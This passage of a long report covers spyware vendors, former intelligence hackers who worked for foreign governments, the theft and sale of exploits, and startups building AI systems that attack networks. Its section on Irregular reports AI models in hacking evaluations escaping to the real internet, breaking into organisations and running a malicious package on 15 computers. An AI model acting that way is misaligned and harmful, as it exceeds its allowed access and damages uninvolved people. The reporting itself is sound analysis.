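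Three companies are too few to show how a founder's rank affects a vendor. NSO became the most famous without a former intelligence commander among its founders, if the press accounts are right. Schneorson's reputation may have helped Paragon win over American investors and agencies, but Paragon also entered the market when NSO's troubles had created an opening for a competitor with a cleaner record. Having a senior officer at the top did not prevent abuse either, since customers of all three companies have faced well-documented accusations of spying on people who were neither terrorists nor criminals.

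### The case for selling spyware

Vendors say they sell to governments, which use the tools against terrorists and serious criminals. Police learn little from an ordinary wiretap when suspects use encrypted messaging apps, so getting into a phone may be the only way to read messages between kidnappers. Roberts and colleagues oppose a complete ban on spyware partly for this reason. They expect that governments without it would press harder for built-in access to everyone's encrypted messages, which would weaken security for people who aren't suspected of any crime.

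It is hard to measure how much good the tools do because agencies keep successful operations secret and few governments have tried to demonstrate legitimate uses. Researchers at Citizen Lab and Amnesty International, meanwhile, look specifically for abuse. The public record therefore overstates the proportion of abuse by an unknown amount. Governments could correct some of this, for example by publishing how many warrants they obtained and how many convictions followed, but most have chosen not to.

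WhatsApp's 2019 lawsuit against NSO gives a rare estimate of how many spyware targets are human rights defenders or journalists. WhatsApp sued over attempts to infect about 1,400 devices, and its investigation found more than 100 such people among the targets, according to Space War's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019). They made up at least 7 per cent of the total. The other 1,300 may include many criminals, but also activists whom WhatsApp did not recognise or officials whom a foreign state wanted to watch. NSO denied the accusations.

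In October 2025 a judge barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users but cut the punitive damages from $167 million to $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). By June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, was accusing NSO of continuing to target users (Bell, 2026, *WhatsApp says spyware maker NSO Group is still targeting its users*). In a new complaint, Meta alleges that NSO tricked users into opening malicious links and tested its products on WhatsApp accounts (The Jerusalem Post, *Meta files suit against Israel's NSO Group for targeting WhatsApp*).

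In September 2026 Citizen Lab confirmed Pegasus infections on the phones of Serbian activists (Starks, 2026, *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*). It has also confirmed that two journalists and two activists in Italy were targeted with Graphite. According to Paganini (2026), in *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite*, European victims of the three spyware products often face years of litigation with few answers because governments cite national security.

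The vendors' defence depends largely on whether they can tell what customers do. Drawing on WIRED's reporting, Sandvik (2026) writes in *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London* that Paragon has no technical way to know whether a customer misuses Graphite or to switch that customer off. After the accusations in Italy, Paragon cancelled its two contracts there without investigating. Yet Paragon also says that Graphite stops working within about 12 hours if it gets no updates. If that is true, Paragon can stop any customer by withholding updates, provided that someone else tells it about the abuse. Sandvik doubts that cancellation is always so effective. Russia used a phone-extraction tool from another company, Cellebrite, on an activist's phone after Cellebrite had cancelled its contract.

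NSO's position may be the opposite. In early December 2026 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that the maker of Pegasus had had full access to Poland's surveillance data, according to headlines in NewsNow's *Pegasus News*. Tusk says the previous government used Pegasus against him, so he is not a neutral witness. If he is right, NSO could have seen whom its customer was watching and can't claim ignorance, and a foreign company had access to some of Poland's most sensitive information.

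The US immigration agency, ICE, has bought the spyware Graphite, according to *Imigrasi-Bea Cukai AS Beli Spyware yang Bisa Ambil Alih Ponsel* (2026), a report by the Indonesian news outlet Republika. Senator Gary Peters has asked the agency to disclose whom it targets and whether anyone independent checks the software's updates.

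## How have foreign governments obtained another state's hackers and tools?

A government that buys Pegasus or Predator gets a finished product and usually depends on the seller to keep it working. Some buyers have instead hired hackers or acquired tools that the maker never meant them to have. The United Arab Emirates hired Americans who had worked for the NSA and, according to press reports, Israelis who had served in Unit 8200. A Russian broker bought exploits that an Australian executive had stolen from his employer.

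### Project Raven

The Emirates are rich and have few citizens, and they have often hired foreigners to build their security forces. In 2009 Erik Prince, the founder of the American security company Blackwater, went there to set up an 800-member brigade, according to DW. That year the government also hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, to help run its cyber programmes while it built its own version of the NSA, the National Electronic Security Authority.

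*Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) gives the fullest account of what followed, drawing partly on a Reuters investigation. American law treats some help with hacking as a military service that needs an export licence, and CyberPoint got one from the State Department. The licence covered the "protection of UAE sovereignty", including collecting information from communications systems inside and outside the country, but did not allow the company to target Americans.

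CyberPoint hired more than a dozen former American intelligence staff, who worked from a converted mansion in Abu Dhabi that they called the Villa (Bing and Schectman, 2019, *Ex-NSA Cyberspies Reveal How They Helped Hack Foes of UAE*). One of them, Lori Stroud, started there two weeks after leaving the NSA. Another, David Evenden, described the job in an interview for Zero Day's *Former NSA Hacker Describes Being Recruited for UAE Spy Program*. He was still at the agency when a headhunter contacted him in June 2014, and he flew to Abu Dhabi on 7 August.

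Evenden believed that he would be defending Emirati networks. In hindsight he thinks the interview should have warned him, because the recruiter asked how he would break into large corporate Windows networks, which terrorist groups don't have. In Abu Dhabi he found that the team did no defensive work. He says the State Department had approved only defence, and CyberPoint's chief executive has always insisted that his staff did only defensive work. The licence seems broader as Van Grack and Folio describe it, because it covered collecting information from foreign communications systems, which is hard to do defensively. Staff couldn't have settled the question, because their managers didn't let them keep a copy of the licence or spend long reading it.

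The targets changed gradually. According to Evenden, the team first used public sources to follow members of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda across borders. Emirati officials then asked whether Qatar was funding terrorists, and the team found it could get into many Qatari ministries. Next they wanted to know which flights the Qatari royal family was taking, and whether Qatar had bribed football officials to win the 2022 World Cup. Ryan Adams, a manager, was good at making each new request sound like part of the team's mission.

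The team first collected Americans' communications incidentally, for example when it intercepted emails between Qatar's Sheikha Moza bint Nasser and Michelle Obama, then First Lady, about a visit to Qatar. Some members helped write a policy on how to handle Americans' data, but their colleagues did not always follow it.

In late 2015 the Emirates moved the project from CyberPoint to a local company, DarkMatter. BusinessLIVE's *DarkMatter, a UAE cyber-security company, is recruiting from the West* (2018) reports that DarkMatter's founder, Faisal al-Bannai, later said 80 per cent of the company's work was for the government and related bodies. Staff who moved got large pay rises, in some cases to more than $200,000 for analysts and nearly $500,000 for managers. Evenden asked who owned DarkMatter, disliked the answer and went home in January 2016. More than half a dozen others also quit. Stroud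 stayed because she believed a promise that she would not have to do the kind of spying Evenden had warned her about. DarkMatter later spied on the Emirati activist Ahmed Mansoor, a British journalist and three American journalists. When Stroud objected, the company sidelined her, and she eventually gave information to the FBI.

### Karma

The team's best-known tool, Karma, let its operators remotely access a target's iPhone through a flaw that Apple has probably fixed since. Reuters reported that the Emirati government had bought Karma from a vendor abroad. According to The Conversation's summary of that reporting, the former NSA staff hired by the Emirates could not take their old tools with them, so the Emirates bought tools for them to use.

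The American charges are mostly consistent with this account. Prosecutors said three of the managers arranged for DarkMatter to buy no-click phone exploits from two American companies, then helped design programs that used the exploits and supervised the spying. So the Emirates bought the exploits, which are the easiest part to copy, and relied on people for the rest. Some files moved as well, because the three also used material that CyberPoint had produced under its licence. None of these accounts shows that anyone took the NSA's own code.

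It is unclear whether Emirati staff learned to do the work without the Americans. Raven became more aggressive after some of the Americans left in 2015, but that doesn't show the Emiratis could work alone, because DarkMatter had kept many of the Americans by paying them more.

### The 2021 settlement

On 14 September 2021 the Justice Department announced charges against Marc Baier, Adams and Daniel Gericke for their work at DarkMatter between December 2015 and November 2019. It charged them with conspiring to provide military services to a foreign state without a licence, and with conspiring to commit computer fraud and access device fraud, which covers the misuse of passwords and similar credentials. The department had never before charged hacking as a breach of the arms export rules.

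The three men did not go to trial. In the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, they admitted the facts, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to its terms. Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, based on what they had earned at DarkMatter. If Baier was among the managers earning nearly half a million dollars a year, his penalty was about a year and a half's pay. All three had to cooperate with the FBI and get approval before taking any job that involved hacking, including teaching it. They also agreed never to hold an American security clearance or work for the Emirates' security agencies again.

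These terms were mild, especially given that CyberPoint had told departing staff they would need a new licence. Van Grack, a former senior national security official at the department, and Folio think prosecutors would have struggled at a trial, where they would have had to prove that the men knew they were breaking the law. The men could have answered that they had done much the same under CyberPoint's licence and believed the work was legal, and that many colleagues had done it too. Van Grack and Folio read the settlement as a warning and expected harsher treatment for the next offenders.

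Evenden drew the opposite lesson, that the department punished the men only for attacking American systems and so told Americans they were free to hack anybody else from abroad. He is probably wrong about the law, because the licensing charge did not depend on who the targets were. But his worry about how former colleagues would understand the settlement is reasonable, and Congress later restricted the jobs that former intelligence staff may take with foreign governments.

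### DarkMatter's Israeli recruits

In March 2019 The New York Times reported that DarkMatter had also hired from NSO Group. NSO had lost a wave of employees in 2017 and paid a private detective to find out where they had gone. According to Calcalist's *Emirati Surveillance Firm Poached NSO Employees*, a group of them, all veterans of Unit 8200, were developing technology for the Emirates at a DarkMatter affiliate's research centre in Cyprus. The Electronic Intifada (2019), a pro-Palestinian outlet, adds that when NSO complained, Emirati officials replied that the Israelis had asked to join.

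Later that year the Israeli newspaper TheMarker published its own report. Kehila's *Former Israeli intelligence unit 8200 soldiers*, a summary of that report, gives the number of recruits as only about 20, based in Cyprus and Singapore, and mentions a rumour that they earned up to $1 million a year. That maximum is at least twice what Evenden says DarkMatter's American managers earned. The rumour may be exaggerated, or the Israelis may have done rarer work, such as writing exploits.

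The evidence about the Israeli recruits is much weaker than the evidence about the Americans at Raven, which rests on former staff who spoke under their own names and on admissions that three managers made under oath. The Israeli evidence comes from a few press investigations, anonymous sources and a detective whose client was angry about losing staff to a competitor. No prosecutor seems to have charged anyone in the Israeli case. Retelling has also introduced errors. The New Arab's *Is this Google-sanctioned Emirati company poaching Israeli intelligence officers?* reported that more than 8,200 former soldiers had left NSO, evidently mistaking the name of Unit 8200 for a headcount. Israel Hayom's *Former members of IDF tech unit helped create UAE spy tool* (December 2019) connected the veterans with ToTok, a messaging app that millions of people had installed and that reportedly passed their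 conversations and locations to its developers. A DarkMatter affiliate reportedly built the app, but this does not show that the recruits worked on it.

Some veterans of the unit probably worked for DarkMatter, though it is uncertain how many there were and what they made. If the reports are right, they worked at NSO between leaving the army and joining DarkMatter, and what they learned there about phone spyware was probably more useful to DarkMatter than anything they remembered from their service. An anonymous source in the industry told Haaretz that the hiring was "de facto smuggling of Israeli intellectual property" without supervision by the defence ministry's export control agency. There is no public evidence that anyone took NSO's code, so the source may have meant the employees' skills.

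Emirati recruiters also looked beyond veterans of famous units. In July 2016 an Italian living in the Emirates offered a job to a security researcher who blogs as evilsocket. The first emails were vague and mentioned an "institutional client". The researcher concluded that Emirati intelligence was behind the offer and published the story (evilsocket's *How the United Arab Emirates Intelligence Tried to Hire Me to Spy* (2016)).

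### Peter Williams

In the third case, Peter Williams took files while staying in his job. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) reports that he worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s. For part of that time he was on a team that examined products for flaws before the government used them on classified networks. By 2016 he was at one of the two Australian exploit companies that L3Harris bought in 2018 and merged into Trenchant, which sells exploits to governments in the Five Eyes alliance.

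In April 2022 Williams opened an encrypted email account under the name John Taylor and wrote to Operation Zero, the Russian broker that later advertised $20 million for phone exploits. Operation Zero says it sells to buyers outside NATO, including the Russian government. Over three years Williams sold the broker eight exploits or exploit components. Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams had full access and could copy files to a portable drive. He then removed anything in them that identified him or the company.

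In Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, the journalist Kim Zetter describes contracts between Williams and Operation Zero that paid him once the buyer had confirmed that the code worked, and paid more if it kept working. One included three months of support at $10,000 a month. Operation Zero therefore wanted some of Williams's skill as well as Trenchant's property. Williams may also have written some of the code himself.

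In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Williams had just become general manager, and the company put him in charge of the inquiry. In February 2025 he suspended a developer, whom Trenchant later fired. The developer has told TechCrunch that he was a scapegoat, and that the company suspected him of leaking Chrome exploits although he worked only on iPhones and had no access to those exploits. Williams also learned that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, but he kept selling. In June 2025 he signed a contract for $500,000 and sent the code only days before an FBI interview. When he explained in that interview how an insider might have stolen the code, he described the method he had used himself. Agents confronted him with the evidence on 6 August, and he confessed.

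He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 a judge in Washington sentenced him to 87 months in prison, and the United States will probably deport him to Australia afterwards.

### Four sums of money

Press reports of the case give very different figures because they measure different things. The contracts promised Williams up to $4 million if every exploit kept working and he provided the agreed support. He received $1.3 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He earned more from his legal work at Trenchant over the same years, more than $2.25 million.

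The $35 million loss estimate came from Williams himself, who told the FBI before he confessed that two of the eight items were worth about that much. Prosecutors later used the figure to demand the same amount in restitution. Williams had sold one of the two items for an initial price of $240,000. The gap is plausible because Trenchant could sell the same exploit to several governments for years, with support, while a thief has to accept what one buyer offers. Nobody outside the case can check the estimate.

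Trenchant and L3Harris gave the court their account of the damage in sealed documents. A closed hearing on the matter was due in May 2026, but the court cancelled it and ordered Williams to pay the two companies $10 million, in addition to the $1.3 million in restitution he already owed. Zero Day does not report how the judge set the amount.

The case also provides rare evidence about whether brokers pay what they advertise. In December 2023 Williams signed a $2 million contract, which matched a price Operation Zero had published that September, so its public offers reflected what it would agree to pay. But he collected only about a third of what his contracts promised, partly because the FBI caught him before the last payments were due.

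### The defence's account

Williams told the court that he had suffered from depression, anxiety and burnout, and was under financial pressure as his family's only earner. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that prosecutors responded by pointing to his spending, including more than $700,000 on holidays.

Williams's lawyer argued that the exploits were "commercial products" that Trenchant could sell to any customer without asking permission, not classified government tools. He also said there was no proof that Williams knew or intended that they would reach the Russian government, and that Williams had picked the ones he thought least likely to do harm. The Justice Department says Trenchant meant the components only for the American government and certain allies. The full title of US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and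 Sale* (2026) calls them US government tools.

The lawyer was right that prosecutors charged Williams with theft of trade secrets, not espionage, and that a more serious charge would have needed proof of intent. But Williams's claim of ignorance is hard to believe, because he had spent years in signals intelligence and sold to a broker that named the Russian government as a customer. He also could not have known which tools would do the least harm once he no longer controlled who used them.

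On the day of the sentencing, the Treasury imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies. One of them, Oleg Kucherov, is a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang whose ransomware has hit American hospitals. The Treasury said Operation Zero had resold some of the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, whom it did not name. The sanctions were the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law against the theft of American trade secrets, according to Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero-day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets*.

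After the case, some activists questioned whether private companies should develop exploits at all. Uren thinks governments can't do without these companies. The NSA wants to keep an exploit secret for years, while the FBI may have to defend its methods in court, so the two can't easily share. Smaller agencies couldn't develop exploits themselves. He expects stricter checks on staff instead. These might not have stopped Williams, who had already worked for an intelligence agency and had no known history of dishonesty. Preventing any one person from copying the code unobserved, and having someone outside the company run the inquiry, would probably have helped more.

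### Did Coruna come from Trenchant?

A week after the sentencing, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) described a set of 23 iPhone exploits that its developers had called Coruna. The exploits form five complete chains and work on iOS versions released between September 2019 and December 2023.

Google tracked Coruna, an iPhone hacking tool, through three groups of users in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it against chosen targets. Google named neither the customer nor the company. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and local services, to attack selected visitors. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on fake finance and cryptocurrency sites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited. They had added their own software for stealing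 cryptocurrency, and some comments in that software's code look as if a language model wrote them. Google wrote that it is "unclear" how Coruna passed between these groups, but it suspects a market in second-hand exploits.

Two former L3Harris employees who knew the company's iPhone tools told TechCrunch anonymously that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). The comments in the code are in fluent English, which is consistent with their account but would fit many other developers. The security company iVerify, which found Coruna independently, thinks the United States very likely built it, though a table in its *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) lists American origin as a fact.

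In 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered that someone was spying on iPhones on its own office network, a campaign it called Operation Triangulation. Kaspersky's *Coruna* compares the code and concludes that one of Coruna's exploits is an updated version of one from that campaign. That exploit shares a common base with four others in Coruna, two of which were written after Kaspersky exposed the campaign. So whoever made Coruna was still working on it in late 2023 and probably had some part in Triangulation. Kaspersky does not name a maker.

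None of this shows that Williams sold Coruna. The dates fit, since he was selling throughout the period and signed his largest contract in December 2023, the month when the latest iPhone software that Coruna could attack came out. But prosecutors have never said publicly which products his eight items attacked, and the number of items can't be matched to Coruna's 23 exploits because Trenchant sold both single components and bundles. The first user Google saw was a surveillance company's customer, not a Russian agency, though Operation Zero could have resold the code. Another employee or a government customer could also have lost it. A victim who captured the code during an attack is a less likely source, because the criminals had a developers' version with the internal names still in it. Schneier's summary, that a Trenchant employee seems to have sold the tool to the Russian government, goes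 beyond the evidence because Williams sold to a broker and what he sold is under seal.

Whatever its origin, Coruna shows that a finished tool can spread widely without its makers. Rocky Cole, a co-founder of iVerify, called it a potential "EternalBlue moment", according to CyberScoop. In November 2026 criminals were still using Coruna and a second kit, DarkSword. Researchers had disclosed DarkSword in March, and within a week a newer version appeared on a public website. *An Instagram ad was all it took* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one group of attackers bought web traffic from an operation that had taken over more than 660 expired web addresses. Thousands of sites, with a combined 135 million visits a month, still ran code from those addresses. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) linked more than 480 advertising domains to a separate campaign that aimed exploits from the two families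 at people in over 47 countries. None of these figures measures how many phones the attackers infected. Coruna doesn't work on an up-to-date iPhone, and unlike the programs that carried EternalBlue, it needs each victim to load a web page.

### Which cases come to light

In all three cases the expertise first passed through a lawful private employer. CyberPoint had a licence, NSO was an established company, and Trenchant supplied allied governments. A post-service restriction covering only a person's first job would probably have allowed each of these moves. The harm came later, when a project changed owners, a rival offered more money or a manager decided to steal.

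The Emirates also appear in all three, since one of the companies sanctioned with Operation Zero is Emirati and another operates there. The Emirates may buy an unusual amount of foreign expertise, but reporters had also been investigating DarkMatter since 2016, and other buyers may have received less scrutiny.

Raven became public because staff objected to its targets and talked to reporters and the FBI. If the Emirates had targeted only suspected terrorists, most of the team might have stayed quiet. Williams was unusually reckless, and the investigation began only because his code had turned up with another broker. A thief who sold once to a buyer who didn't resell would be much harder to catch. According to SecurityWeek, the CIA warned in 2021 of a growing trend of foreign governments hiring former American intelligence officers, which suggests that officials knew of more cases than have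 reached court.

The known cases also involve people from the United States, Israel and Australia, where courts and newspapers publish a good deal. A former Russian or Chinese military hacker working abroad would be less likely to appear in the record. Most departing staff probably never do this. Even if the estimate of 20 Israelis is right, that is less than 2 per cent of the people who leave Unit 8200 in a single year.

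Theft by a senior executive is probably the rarest route. Zetter writes that developers of hacking tools for NATO governments have sold to outside buyers before, but that they were generally independent researchers selling their own work to countries that cooperate with the United States, such as Israel or the Emirates. Sales like these seldom lead to a trial, so there is no good way to count them.

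## Are former military hackers building AI systems that attack?

Some are, but people from universities and technology companies founded several of the best-funded firms in this business. The founders' backgrounds matter because an AI system that finds and exploits security flaws does part of a trained hacker's work for customers who never hire one. Limits on departing soldiers would slow the spread of these systems if building them requires military experience, but would not apply to people who can learn enough at Google or GitHub.

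These companies sell to government agencies that want to break into other people's networks, businesses that want to find the weak points in their own, and AI laboratories that want to know what damage their models could do. The software goes through many of the same steps for all three, and the main difference is whether the target's owner agreed to the attack.

### Twenty

Twenty, a company in Arlington, Virginia, builds AI systems that help American military hackers break into networks faster. Former military hackers and security professionals founded it in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025). Its chief executive, Joe Lin, says the company exists to "industrialize cyber warfare", as quoted in Axios' *Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion* (2026).

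The executives' careers are public because Twenty advertises them on its website, which is Griffin's (2026) source for them in *The Pentagon is spending millions of dollars on AI Hackers*. Lin was a Navy Reserve officer and then a vice president at Palo Alto Networks, a large security company. He joined when it bought Expanse, where he had helped national security clients find weak points in their networks. Leo Olson, the chief technology officer, was an Army signals intelligence officer and also worked at Expanse. Skyler Onken, who runs engineering, spent more than a decade at Cyber Command and in the Army. Only Onken's published career points clearly to an offensive command, and outsiders don't know what he did there.

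Twenty's customers are better documented than most. Federal contracting records show a Cyber Command contract from the summer of 2025 worth up to $12.6 million and a Navy research contract worth $240,000. Lin told Axios that the company also works for the intelligence community but gave no details. In June 2026 investors valued Twenty at $1 billion, nearly 80 times the most it could earn from the two known contracts. They may know of secret contracts or expect bigger ones.

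It is harder to tell how much the software does by itself. Griffin quotes the company's website as promising "automated, continuous operations across hundreds of targets". Washington Technology's *Twenty closes $100M Series B round for offensive cyber tech development* (2026) says the tools still require human judgment. Both could be true if a person chooses the targets and the software does most of the rest. However, nobody outside the government seems to have tested the product.

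Twenty's job advertisements mention CrewAI, a free program for coordinating AI agents, and "persona development", which in this trade usually means making fake online accounts convincing. Anyone can download CrewAI, so any advantage the company gets from its military experience is probably in knowing which parts of an operation to automate and what Cyber Command will buy.

Older contractors were selling AI to military hackers before Twenty, and on a larger scale. Two Six Technologies has worked since about 2020 on a project called IKE, which uses AI mostly to assist human operators. Griffin puts its contract at $90 million in 2020 and $190 million by 2024, about fifteen times the ceiling of Twenty's contract. Twenty is unusual more for its venture funding and openness than for selling AI to military hackers.

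### Attacking customers who ask for it

Many businesses pay specialists to break into their systems and report how they did it, a service called penetration testing. A test used to cost about $30,000 and take two weeks (Lazarus, 2026, *Why Lightspeed and Wiz’s Assaf Rappaport bet $37 million*), so most companies tested rarely. Several start-ups now sell AI agents that run these tests continuously.

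Tenzai comes closest to the Israeli pattern. Pavel Gurvich, the Unit 81 veteran who co-founded Guardicore, started it in May 2025 with three former Guardicore colleagues and Aner Mazursky, formerly of the security company Snyk. Within about six months they had raised $75 million, with 18 employees and no paying customers (Ynetnews, *Israeli cybersecurity startup Tenzai raises record $75M Seed*). Battery Ventures, one of the lead investors, had also backed Guardicore and the spyware company Paragon.

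Tenzai's press release (2025) described its founders as "veteran offensive cyber experts". Ynetnews reports that they first met in Israeli military intelligence, though it also says that Mazursky met Gurvich by chance. Gurvich left the army in 2013, years before language models could test a network, so his service can't have taught him to build Tenzai's product. It did give him several of the people he built it with, as well as a first company, whose $650 million sale would impress investors more than the name of any military unit.

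A Security has the opposite reputation. *No degree, no elite army unit*, a 2026 profile by Wullman, describes how its chief executive, Yossi Torati, left an ultra-Orthodox religious school at 17 without having studied English, maths or science there. He taught himself English and computers and became an army officer, but not in Unit 8200. He then spent six years at Sygnia, an Israeli company that investigates computer break-ins, and worked on cases in roughly 40 countries. Investigators reconstruct what attackers did from the traces they leave, so Torati could learn a good deal about attacking without carrying out attacks on a state's orders.

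Torati is a weaker counter-example than the headline suggests. Lazarus lists Unit 8200 among the places where his two co-founders, Omer Gull and Yuval Itzchakov, got their experience, along with the Israeli security companies Check Point and Hunters. Torati may not have needed experience in the unit himself because a colleague had it. Most of what is known about the product comes from Torati. He says all the customers are large organisations but won't say how many there are. He also says that in one trial, at a customer he doesn't name, the software found 1.2 million sensitive records that had been exposed for seven years.

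XBOW is the better counter-example. Its founder, Oege de Moor, was a computer science professor at Oxford who developed software that searches code for flaws and later worked at the code-sharing site GitHub. In March 2026 XBOW raised $120 million at a valuation of more than $1 billion, more than Tenzai and A Security had raised together. RunSybil sells AI agents that hack a company's software to find its weaknesses. Its chief executive, Ari Herbert-Voss, was OpenAI's first security hire, and its investors include a fund that the AI laboratory Anthropic runs with Menlo Ventures, as Goldman (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*. De Moor and Herbert-Voss knew how to make software search for flaws, the skill a military unit would have found hardest to teach until recently.

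### Irregular

Irregular, an Israeli company founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs, tests AI models for the labs that make them. It puts a model in a simulated network to see whether the model can, for example, get past antivirus software or carry out an attack by itself. The labs want to know this before they release the model.

Irregular's founders, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, met through competitive debating, and both reached the top of the world rankings. Lahav did AI research at IBM, and Nevo managed projects at Google Research, including models that detect wildfires, according to CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. Press profiles don't connect either of them with a military hacking unit. Most Jewish Israeli men serve, so both may well have been soldiers, and they could have had hacking training that the profiles leave out. But Israeli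 founders who served in a famous unit usually mention it, so the omission is some evidence that neither did. The company's 50 employees may include veterans.

Investors from the veterans' circle backed them anyway, so these investors, at least, do not require founders to have served in a particular unit. Assaf Rappaport, the Unit 81 veteran who co-founded Wiz, invested in both Irregular and A Security.

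Irregular's customer list is unusually well confirmed for a start-up, because customers named the company when they disclosed incidents in its tests. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that a model had reached the real internet from one of these tests. Anthropic's models had been told that they had no internet access. They broke into real organisations, mostly through weak passwords and similar security lapses, and in one case uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked the company in August whether other clients had the same problem, and it declined to answer. Google disclosed a case in September.

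Irregular has accepted part of the blame, saying that it set up the internet connection wrongly and that the configuration of its customers' software contributed. The mistake was in containment, not in hacking skill. Military staff have experience of this problem because their commands also need closed practice networks, but nobody can say whether a veteran would have caught this error. Nevo says the customers stayed. By late September the company was negotiating to raise money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, up from $450 million a year earlier, though Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) notes that the deal was not final.

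### Mars Security, Alma Labs and a company without a name

Some veterans of offensive units run companies that sell defensive products instead. Mars Security, which came out of secrecy in July 2026 with 16 employees, tracks what attackers are doing and adjusts its customers' protections to match. Its chief executive, Shahaf Galili, served for more than twenty years in what The Jerusalem Post's *Mars Security attempts to close the growing gap between hackers and defenders* calls elite cyber units, and he says that he and his colleagues carried out offensive operations around the world. TLV Partners, an Israeli venture fund, backs the company, but neither has published the amount, and Mars names no customers.

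Galili told the newspaper that "code skill and knowledge became a commodity" because of AI. He also says that his team's hands-on experience sets Mars apart from its competitors. Both claims could be true if AI has made it easy to write attack code but not to judge where to go once inside a network. That would match the division between exploits and operations in older cyber work. But Galili is selling that judgment, so he would probably say it matters even if it didn't.

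Alma Labs makes a platform that teaches middle-school pupils about AI, and is talking to several government offices. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 during the Hamas attack of October 2023, registered the company in February 2026. The Yeshiva World's *EX-8200 CHIEF* (2026), which summarises a report in Globes, says he and his partner Uri David Alter each own 48.2 per cent. Sariel has also joined the management of Decart, an AI company that two of his former subordinates founded, according to CTech's *Former Unit 8200 commander Yossi Sariel joins AI unicorn Decart*.

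The third company doesn't exist yet. Idan Nurick, co-founder and chief executive of Paragon, has resigned to start a new cyberattack company, according to Globes' *Paragon founder set to launch new cyber startup* (2026). Ehud Schneorson, the former Unit 8200 commander who founded Paragon with him, is due to join later. The Swish fund and Sean Maguire of the venture firm Sequoia have agreed in principle to back the company at a valuation in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Swish and Sequoia also invested in Irregular. The new company has no product, no name and only one certain founder, so the investors would be paying for what Nurick and Schneorson have already done. How much it will rely on AI is unknown.

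Nurick's possible technical partner, whom Globes calls Lieutenant Colonel D., is a Talpiot programme graduate from one of the army's technological units. About four years ago the army paid for him to study at Stanford, where he helped to found a venture capital fund. He then returned to the army, and his shares in the fund were frozen. By September he was on leave before his discharge and had many job offers. If he joins, Nurick's company will get recent military knowledge, which Gurvich could no longer offer Tenzai.

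### Skills that move the other way

Unit 8200 also gains AI expertise from companies when its veterans return for reserve duty. The army called up large numbers of reservists after the Hamas attack, and press investigations in 2025, including by +972 Magazine and The New York Times, reported that some who worked at firms such as Google, Microsoft and Meta joined AI projects in the unit. One project was a language model trained on intercepted Arabic conversations. Such a model analyzes messages rather than finding software flaws, so the reports are evidence that AI skill entered an intelligence unit, but not that reservists built systems that break into computers. The reports rely largely on anonymous sources.

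A reservist who builds language models at work and serves in the unit for several weeks carries knowledge from each to the other. A post-service restriction would not ordinarily apply to reservists, because they have not fully left the service.

American agencies rely more on buying. In 2026, Cyber Command has money set aside for AI for the first time, and it is using that money to try out commercial products. Its first AI officer said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that it also wants to be able to switch between models, including ones developed outside the United States. An agency that can switch depends less on any one laboratory, but it still needs people who know how to use a model in an operation. It can get them from a firm like Twenty, which hired some of them from Cyber Command.

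Former intelligence officials have also joined AI laboratories. The best-known is Paul Nakasone, who led both the NSA and Cyber Command and joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, a few months after he retired. Directors oversee the company and don't write exploits, so his appointment is weak evidence about who does the technical work. Laboratories also employ specialists to protect their models from theft and to test what the models can do in an attack. Some of these specialists have probably worked for intelligence agencies, since the skills overlap, but the laboratories don't publish figures.

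### How thin the data are

Six of these companies already sell, or are building, AI that attacks systems or tests whether other AI can.

| Company | Intended customers | Founders' or leaders' earlier work | Reported funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty | US military and intelligence agencies | Navy Reserve, Army signals intelligence, Cyber Command, Palo Alto Networks | $138 million |
| Tenzai | Businesses | Israeli military intelligence, Guardicore, Snyk | $75 million |
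| A Security | Businesses | Sygnia, Check Point, Hunters, Unit 8200 | $37 million |
| XBOW | Businesses | Oxford University, GitHub | $120 million in one round |
| RunSybil | Businesses | OpenAI | $40 million |
| Irregular | AI laboratories, governments | IBM, Google | $80 million |

The answer depends on who counts as a former military hacker. Three of the six companies have a leader with a background in military intelligence or hacking. If only chief executives who served in a unit known for such work count, the number falls to one, Gurvich. The three companies with veterans had raised $250 million and the other three at least $240 million, so investors don't seem to favour either group by much.

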